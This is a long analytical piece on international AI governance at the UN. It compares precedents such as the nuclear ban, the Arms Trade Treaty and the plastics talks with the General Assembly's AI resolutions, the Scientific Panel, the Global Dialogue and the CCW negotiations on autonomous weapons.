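Under the mandate, the conference followed the Assembly's rules of procedure, so no participant had a veto. It needed only about four weeks of meetings, and on 7 July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1 (the Netherlands), with 1 abstention. The talks were quick partly because no participant had nuclear weapons to give up. For the same reason, the negotiators could not work out in detail how inspectors would verify that a state had dismantled its arsenal. They left that to an international authority that the parties would choose later.

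The nuclear ban treaty entered into force in 2021 and has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and expressed alarm that states were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). On that evidence,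 the ban has not yet changed the nuclear-armed states' behaviour.

The sponsors can fairly reply that including the nuclear powers has not worked well either. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which five of them take part, ended in 2026 without consensus for the third time in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February of that year, also according to allAfrica. A treaty without the nuclear powers may have been the only new one available. Its value depends on whether stigma can influence governments over several decades, and five years is too short to tell.

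### The Arms Trade Treaty: a veto for the United States

The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty made the opposite choice. They wanted common rules on when a state must refuse to export weapons, for example because the buyer would use them to commit war crimes. In 2006 the United States, the largest exporter, cast the only vote against resolution 61/89, which began a study of the idea. In October 2009 the Obama administration offered to join the negotiations if the conference worked by consensus. Campaigners warned that this would give every government a veto, but the sponsors accepted the condition. Only Zimbabwe voted against the mandate that December.

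The United States was one of the first to use the rule. On the last day of the conference, in July 2012, it asked for more time, Russia and several others agreed, and the conference ended without a treaty. The Assembly called a second conference for March 2013 under the same rule. American objections also affected the text. It places fewer obligations on ammunition, which the United States had wanted to leave out, than on weapons.

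On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft of the Arms Trade Treaty. The sponsors had prepared for this by including, in the resolution that convened the second conference, a request that its president report the outcome to the General Assembly. They took the unchanged draft to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not become a party. China, which had abstained in 2013, joined in 2020. Russia and India have not joined. The consensus rule brought the United States into the negotiations and won its vote, but it also led to one failed conference and a weaker text. The United States still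 did not become a party, which the sponsors could not have known in 2009.

### Plastics: a consensus mandate that settled too little

No government formally objected to the plastics mandate, and the preparation for it looked thorough. An expert group had met four times between 2018 and 2020. Peru and Rwanda then sought support for their draft at a ministerial conference in September 2021 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 29 May*, 2023). Japan proposed a narrower alternative about plastic in the sea, and India proposed one that relied on voluntary measures. Governments merged the ideas, and the UN Environment Assembly adopted resolution 5/14 by consensus on 2 March 2022.

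The merged text did not resolve the main disagreement. In the United Nations Environment Assembly's *End plastic pollution* (2022), governments asked for a legally binding instrument that "addresses the full life cycle of plastic", which would ordinarily include production. But the same paragraph calls for sustainable production through measures such as product design and waste management, neither of which limits how much plastic a country makes. It also allows the instrument to include both binding and voluntary approaches. A government that wanted caps on production and a government that wanted better recycling could therefore both support the resolution in good faith.

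The resolution did not include a decision rule either. Delegates at a preparatory meeting in Dakar failed to agree on voting rights for bodies such as the EU, and those at the first negotiating session, in Uruguay, postponed the subject. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia and India objected even to electing the committee's officers by vote, because this might set a precedent. China, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina supported the objection, according to Down To Earth's *Slow progress on treaty to end global plastic pollution*. The main dispute was over draft rule 38.1, which would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus fails.

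After three days the committee agreed on a statement that recorded the dispute without resolving it. The statement said that if anyone invoked the rule, "members will recall this lack of agreement", as quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023* (2023). India said it took this to mean the committee would never use the rule. In a briefing the following spring, *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), campaigners complained that a handful of countries were still refusing to adopt any rules of procedure unless the option of voting on substance was removed. The committee has since worked under provisional rules. It does vote on people, and in February 2026 it held a secret ballot to choose a new chair, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

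The negotiators missed their target of finishing by the end of 2024. When they met again in Geneva in August 2025, 183 states took part. Two days before the end, the chair circulated a text with no provisions on scope or sustainable production, and dozens of delegations criticised it. He issued another just after midnight on the last day, and the session closed that morning without agreement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the session.

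Much of the argument in Geneva was about what governments had authorised in 2022. Iran said that harmful chemicals were outside the mandate. Azerbaijan regretted attempts to go beyond it, while Uruguay thought that the chair's last text was in line with it. Indonesia wanted the Environment Assembly to issue a new mandate. Some 120 countries proposed letting the treaty's future conference of the parties take decisions by a two-thirds vote, which others opposed.

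The dispute has hardly moved since. The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, has held informal meetings of delegation heads and written a guide for the next round. *A Gut Punch*, by the marine conservation group Ocean Conservancy, quotes a possible scope clause in the guide that would exclude "[levels of] production" of basic plastics from the treaty. The square brackets mark words that governments have yet to settle. Ocean Conservancy called the text a disgrace. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia are among those opposing any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

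An agreed voting rule might not have saved the talks. Even under a two-thirds rule, 51 opponents could defeat a production limit that 100 states supported. If the limit passed, several of the largest producers would probably stay out. But with a clear rule, both sides would have known early how many votes they needed, and the reluctant states, which can now simply wait, would have had more reason to offer a compromise.

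### How far the five cases resemble AI

The United States and China have the leading AI companies, so control of frontier AI is more concentrated than control of anything in these cases, including nuclear weapons. The usefulness of a precedent depends largely on whether its treaty could work without the states that had the most to lose.

The cybercrime treaty is a poor guide to the prospects for a treaty limiting frontier AI. Every country's police want evidence from abroad, so almost every government gains something by joining the cybercrime treaty. A treaty on AI-enabled fraud, or on sharing reports of AI incidents, might attract former opponents in the same way. A treaty restricting AI development would require the two leading states to give up an advantage, and its benefits to them would be less obvious.

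The tax talks are a better match for rules on AI products. A government can set conditions for AI services sold in its territory, as it can tax sales there, and the governments of several large markets could agree on common conditions without American or Chinese consent. They could expect the sort of pressure Canada faced. Their rules would also not cover any system that a company built and used internally but never sold abroad.

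A ban on superintelligence could easily turn out like the nuclear ban, although the countries outside the two leading states have some leverage that the parties to the nuclear ban lack. AI companies need foreign customers and advanced chips, which are made mostly in Taiwan with Dutch machines. It is doubtful how far the governments concerned would use this leverage against an ally. The Netherlands, for example, cast the only vote against the nuclear ban.

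If the United States or China agreed to general AI talks at all, it would probably ask for decisions by consensus, as the United States did in the arms trade talks. Sponsors could accept and plan to take a blocked text to the General Assembly. That worked in 2013 because the three objectors sold few weapons and most of the big exporters were willing to vote for the treaty or abstain. If the United States or China objected to an AI treaty, the Assembly could still adopt it, but the treaty would begin without one of the states it most needed to bind.

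Governments negotiating over plastics disagree about whether to limit production or only to manage what happens afterwards. On AI, they would similarly disagree about whether to limit the training of powerful systems or only their use. The Council of Europe's convention already refers to the "lifecycle" of AI systems, and a global mandate could easily borrow the word. Supporters of limits on training would read it as including such limits, and opponents would not. Sponsors who wanted these limits would do better to name them in the mandate and settle the voting rule at the same time. They would probably lose consensus and would then need enough votes to go ahead without it.

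## What the General Assembly has decided on AI

Between March 2024 and August 2025 the General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all by consensus. None of them opens treaty negotiations. The last one created a scientific panel and an annual discussion forum. In February 2026 the United States forced a vote on the panel's members, and in November the Second Committee was divided in a vote on a Russian draft about the work of the two bodies. The Assembly deals with military AI separately, mainly through its First Committee.

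| Date | Text | Who led | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | United States | No vote | Encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | China | No vote | Encourages help for developing countries |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Sweden and Zambia | No vote | Commits members to a panel, a forum and a later review |
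| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote | Creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel | Secretary-General | 117, 2, 2 | Fills the Panel's 40 seats |
| November 2026 | Draft on the Panel and the Dialogue | Russia | 79, 57, 47 (in committee) | None until the plenary votes |

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

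More than 120 other states backed the American draft that became resolution 78/265, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), a reprint of a UN News report. The British newspaper Morning Star lists China among the co-sponsors. In the resolution's strongest paragraph, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. A government could cite that paragraph to support a ban on some kinds of facial recognition, for example. But the Assembly did not name any such systems or assign anyone to identify them.

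The Chinese resolution, 78/311, deals with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. In it the Assembly also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This was probably aimed at American limits on chip exports, to which China had long objected. The United States still supported the resolution, which did not oblige it to change anything.

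The two governments could back each other's drafts because neither draft created a body, set a deadline or limited what anyone could build. The two resolutions are useful for a future treaty mainly as a source of agreed wording. For example, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" reappears in resolution 79/325.

### The Global Digital Compact

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Both are political agreements, so no state has to ratify them. Russia tried at the last minute to add a paragraph on non-interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

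A few days earlier, an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General had published seven recommendations on AI, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisers also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. In the Compact, governments committed to the panel and the dialogue, which were among the cheapest of these ideas. They asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary funding. They left the design of both bodies to later talks and agreed to review the whole Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session.

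### How governments negotiated resolution 79/325

Governments took more than seven months to design the AI panel and dialogue. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they first met informally on 17 January 2025. They received a paper of possible elements at the end of February and a first draft on 19 March, and by 12 May they had reached their fifth reading of that draft. Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the talks, took the result to the plenary without going through a Main Committee. The Assembly adopted it on 26 August. A mandate for treaty talks would give governments much more to argue about, so its sponsors should probably allow at least as long.

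The statements on the day of adoption were friendly but guarded. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said that nobody should mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on its core priorities, such as capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant. The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI text, although at the same meeting it demanded one on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. Its willingness to stand alone on that resolution suggests that it found the AI text tolerable.

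### What the Scientific Panel may do

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members with three-year terms. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests.

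The Panel's main task is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It works from existing research and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could therefore report that no known test reliably detects a particular dangerous capability, but it could not recommend that states ban systems with that capability.

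The Panel cannot negotiate because its members serve in a personal capacity, and nothing they agree on commits their governments. The Assembly also restricted the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. For example, the Panel can assess how hospitals use a general-purpose model, but not how an air force uses the same model.

A scientific body without negotiating powers can help to bring about a treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, completed its first assessment in August 1990. The report gave governments a common account of the problem just before they had to decide whether to negotiate. That December the General Assembly created a committee to negotiate a climate convention, and the convention was ready for signature in June 1992.

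Governments do not approve the AI Panel's report, and this could weaken the Panel's influence. By contrast, they approve the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line, so they find it hard to disown the findings later. Not needing approval lets the AI Panel work faster and more freely, but a government that dislikes its conclusions can dismiss them as the opinions of 40 individuals.

### What the Global Dialogue may do

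The Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and to share best practices. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Council of Europe's negotiators met for 33 days to write their convention. At two days a year, the Dialogue would need more than 16 years to meet for that long.

Companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in the Dialogue alongside governments. The Assembly listed seven subjects for it, including safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches. The last of these suggests that countries will keep their own rules and try to make them fit together, rather than adopt common rules through a treaty.

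The only regular product is a summary written by two co-chairs. Governments do not adopt it, so it does not commit them to anything. The Assembly also provided no new money, so the Secretariat must support both bodies from existing resources. Delegates from poorer countries depend on voluntary donations for their travel.

In paragraph 8 of the resolution, however, the Assembly also required the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to consult governments in order to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. This is the only point in the process at which governments are supposed to agree on anything substantive, and their understandings will serve only as material for the Compact review and later discussions.

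The Assembly could pass another resolution turning the Dialogue into a negotiating body, but that would probably be a mistake. Governments seldom make concessions in front of companies and campaigners, and many value the Dialogue because it is open. Sponsors of a treaty would do better to ask for a separate negotiating committee.

### The vote on the Panel's members

By February 2026 the United States had come to oppose the two bodies. When the Secretary-General's list of 40 names came before the Assembly, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly had given neither body the power to regulate,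 so she was apparently objecting to what they might lead to.

The Assembly appointed the AI Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

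America's closest partners did not take the same position. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, repeated a call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include developing countries fairly.

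The February vote is good evidence that the United States cannot stop the Assembly from setting up modest institutions on AI, but much weaker evidence that governments support a treaty. Many of the 117 governments were approving a list of experts whose reports will not bind them, and some would certainly oppose limits on their own companies. The experts' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the same Panel will serve throughout the Compact review.

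### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, perhaps because it counted people differently. On either count, more than four fifths of the UN's members were represented. No AI summit held outside the UN has come close to that share.

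The format left little room for bargaining. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a United Nations transcript of part of the second day, gives the programme for that afternoon: an hour and a half for statements by ministers and heads of delegation, another hour and a half for a discussion with companies and civil society, and half an hour for the closing ceremony. Earlier in the day, a panellist from the AI industry worried that governance rules could be out of date by the time anyone finalised them. Three UN agencies then presented an online directory of the UN's own AI work. Only 87 of the 623 UN capacity-building projects they had counted involved more than one UN body.

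The Panel presented a preliminary report, which its members had written in three months. At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially children's safety, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He seems to have left open whether the agreement would be a treaty.

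The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary after the meeting. The recurring themes CADE identifies in it are divides between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation among governments and other groups. They do not include a treaty or, apparently, limits on the most advanced systems, which would be the main purpose of several of the proposed treaties. This is partly because most of the governments in Geneva have no leading AI company to restrain and have schools, hospitals and businesses that lack the computing power to use AI well.

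### Calls for a convention

Two months later, Türkiye clearly called for a treaty during the Assembly's annual general debate. On 22 September 2026 its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). His speech has no procedural effect unless Türkiye or another member follows it with a draft resolution.

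Other speeches in the same week suggest what such a draft would have to contain. Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub that would give every country access to AI's basic benefits. If a mandate dealt only with restrictions, developing countries would be asked to vote for a treaty that did little for them and might keep them behind. Including access and technology transfer would attract more of them but make it harder to persuade the United States. The governments most worried about frontier AI have not yet had to decide whether to accept that trade-off, because nobody has put a draft mandate to a vote.

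### What Russia's draft asks for

In November 2026 Russia brought its own draft on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee. The draft had four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. That is far fewer than the more than 120 that the United States had gathered in 2024.

In the draft's 13 paragraphs, members would take stock of both bodies' first year, confirm their support for them, and affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. The draft also stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, and "digital sovereignty", a government's control over the technology and data used in its country. These details come from *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news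 agency РАПСИ. By all accounts, the draft would not open treaty talks or create a new body.

Some of the wording is hard to object to. Коммерсантъ quotes a sentence saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and the American resolution of 2024 contains a matching sentence. Russia had also removed some passages that others disliked. РАПСИ reports that during the talks critics had accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology.

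### Why the Second Committee split

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, drawing on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions. Russian reports, including Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), give 42, which would not change the result. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Коммерсантъ published the result before midnight on the 24th in New York, so the committee must have voted by then.

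The opponents gave several reasons, which EconoTimes summarises:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, although the Assembly had already listed open models as a subject for the Dialogue in 2025.
- Ireland, for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance.
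- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom pointed out that the text did not have consensus.

The procedural complaint is serious. The process the EU meant was presumably the Compact review. Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to look for common understandings among all governments as material for that review. If the Second Committee adopted its own text on AI governance every autumn, a majority could settle the wording by vote before the co-chairs had started. Russia denied that it was duplicating anything. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states were using pretexts to delay important decisions, and that some of them opposed giving priority to developing countries' needs or expressing concern about the concentration of AI in a few companies and states.

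Both sides are probably partly right. The EU, Canada and Australia had defended the Panel and the Dialogue against the United States nine months earlier, so they are unlikely to have wanted to weaken them now. They would also have been reluctant to vote for almost any Russian text while the war in Ukraine continued. But a more generous promise of technology transfer would have required them to give something up, and by objecting to procedure they could avoid saying so.

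Two governments outside these camps gave more specific explanations. Mexico voted for the draft but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. It seems to have accepted the draft's aims while warning against using them to extend either body's role. Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. A sponsor who included a travel fund in a treaty mandate might win votes like Zambia's at little cost.

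### What the numbers mean for a treaty mandate

A simple majority was enough in committee. Under a two-thirds rule, Russia would have needed 12 opponents to vote in favour instead. If all 57 opponents had still voted against, it would have needed 114 votes in favour, which would have meant winning over 35 of the 47 states that abstained.

Russia also won 79 votes for the cybercrime talks in 2019, so on numbers alone a coalition of this size could open negotiations on an AI treaty. But a mandate would be a much bigger request than the November draft, and Mexico's statement suggests that some of the 79 might not support it. Some of the 57, on the other hand, might support a mandate written by a government they trusted. The EU and several of the others have already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so they do not object to AI treaties in principle.

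The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many governments want a treaty. It suggests that consensus on AI is now very hard to reach, since the committee divided over a text that proposed no treaty or new body and included some American wording. A sponsor from outside the main rivalries, such as Costa Rica, would probably do better than Russia, the United States or China.

The plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Approval would give the majority's wording some standing before the next round of talks, but it would not change the powers of the Panel or the Dialogue.

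### The New York Dialogue in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026, the President of the Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs. They will have to run the consultations on priority areas. The Assembly did not set a decision rule for these consultations, but its request that governments "agree" on "common understandings" suggests they will need consensus. In that case, the United States could keep any mention of a treaty out of the result, if it takes part at all.

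Supporters of a treaty could still use the consultations to try to get a specific danger listed as a priority area, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons, without insisting on a particular form of response. Governments that accepted the danger in 2027 would find it harder to argue a year later that there was nothing to negotiate about. If governments could not agree, the co-chairs could still report which ideas had wide support, and a sponsor would at least learn where to look for votes.

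### The review of the Global Digital Compact

The Assembly has assigned the Compact review to its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year, so accounts that place the review in 2027 and those that place it in 2028 can both be right. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, by Tony Oweke, expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

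Oweke describes a wide range of possible results. Governments could renew the Panel and the Dialogue as they are, or let the Dialogue produce a negotiated outcome. They could also start an intergovernmental process aimed at a legal instrument on AI, or decide that the two bodies have failed and end the UN's AI mandate. The last result looks unlikely because only two states opposed the Panel in the February vote. Doing nothing would probably not end the Dialogue either, because the Assembly decided to hold it annually and set no final year.

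The review is a convenient occasion for a treaty mandate, but the Assembly does not have to wait for it. At the review, ministers will be paying attention, the Panel will have published at least two reports, and governments will have to discuss the future of the UN's AI work anyway. But the Compact was a consensus text, and many governments will want its review to end in consensus too. Sponsors who expect a vote might prefer to put the mandate in a separate resolution, so that a dispute over the treaty does not delay the Panel's renewal.

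Even a successful decision at the review might not lead quickly to negotiations. In the tax process, 26 months passed between the African Group's first resolution, in December 2022, and the first meeting of the negotiating committee. If governments took a similar first step on AI at the review and then moved at the same speed, talks would begin between the end of 2029 and late 2030. The nuclear ban talks opened only three months after their mandate, but the sponsors of that treaty had already decided what it should prohibit.

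## Autonomous weapons: an AI mandate under a consensus rule

At the UN, governments have come closer to treaty talks on autonomous weapons than on any other AI subject. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in a forum in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 a clear majority of the states there tried to turn the discussions into negotiations, but failed because the forum works by consensus.

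### The weapons convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, covers weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians and soldiers alike. It is a framework convention whose rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, each binding only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an obvious model for autonomous weapons, because states banned those lasers before they came into use. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. More than 60 UN members have not joined and have no say in its decisions.

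The parties decide by consensus, but Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of them call a conference to consider a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring this option in September 2026. States must still adopt any new protocol in the same way as they adopted the convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore probably start talks over one state's objection, but could not adopt a protocol over it.

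According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal expert meetings from 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. They have since strengthened its mandate in small steps. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

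Those four words meant that the elements could go into either a treaty or a non-binding document, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the mandate. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls the wording "a carefully crafted formula". Governments had negotiated the wording without campaign groups in the room, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

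### What the experts agreed

The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft he revised as the talks went on. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

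The experts agreed on a description of the weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" them. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the person planning the attack has already chosen the specific target and the moment to strike. The experts also listed precautions, under which armed forces should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against biased data and excessive trust in the machine. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

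The experts could not agree on what to prohibit beyond what the laws of war already forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, pointed out that a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had wide support but was left out of the final text. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Governments could all accept the report partly because it added so little to their existing obligations.

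### What governments wanted next

The group recommended that the parties decide its future in November 2026 at their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Governments went to the conference with very different plans, and 日本時事新聞 compares these with the result.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
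| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft ready for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft ready for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is reasonable, but a government can drop a non-binding commitment as quickly as it adopted it.

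Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covered autonomous weapons, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". India asked for enough time to continue deliberations. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and against parallel sets of rules in other forums.

China's position is less clear. According to *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, China publicly favours a legally binding instrument. In September, though, its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", and in October China abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a text calling for negotiations. China could remain vague because Russia and the United States were already resisting a treaty.

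Supporters of negotiations included Austria, South Africa and Switzerland, though Switzerland was also open to a mixture of binding and political commitments. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would not settle anything. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if the parties renewed the old mandate anyway. France said it could support negotiations but would accept whatever mandate could win consensus. This flexibility could help the parties reach agreement, but opponents could also see that France would settle for less.

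By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service Jurist, describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting an instrument or being open to negotiating one. They were roughly three quarters of the parties, enough to carry a decision in almost any body that votes.

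### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. The adopted document does not name the states that objected, but Jurist also reports that American and Russian opposition prevented a mandate for a treaty.

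The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's operative parts were all in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

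At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft contained neither expression, and the mandate was to "elaborate" an instrument. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in his video message.

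The loss of "protocol" probably mattered more than the loss of "negotiate" a few hours later, which angered campaigners most. A mandate to "elaborate" still opens treaty talks if it names a treaty as the product, as the cybercrime mandate did. Under this mandate, the product could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a restatement of existing law.

Russia's delegation could wait, because a conference that ended without any decision would have left the expert group with no mandate for 2027, which would have troubled the majority more than Russia. Each time the majority offered weaker wording, that wording became the starting point for the next request. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold reports that delegates suspected this was a tactic, but either way nobody in Geneva could persuade him to change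 his position.

### What the new mandate allows

The group will meet for ten days a year. Its first two sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. It will build on the elements agreed in 2026, consider whether the laws of war need developing, and report to the parties' meeting in 2028. The report must recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

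Officials presented this as progress. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were putting the problem off for two more years.

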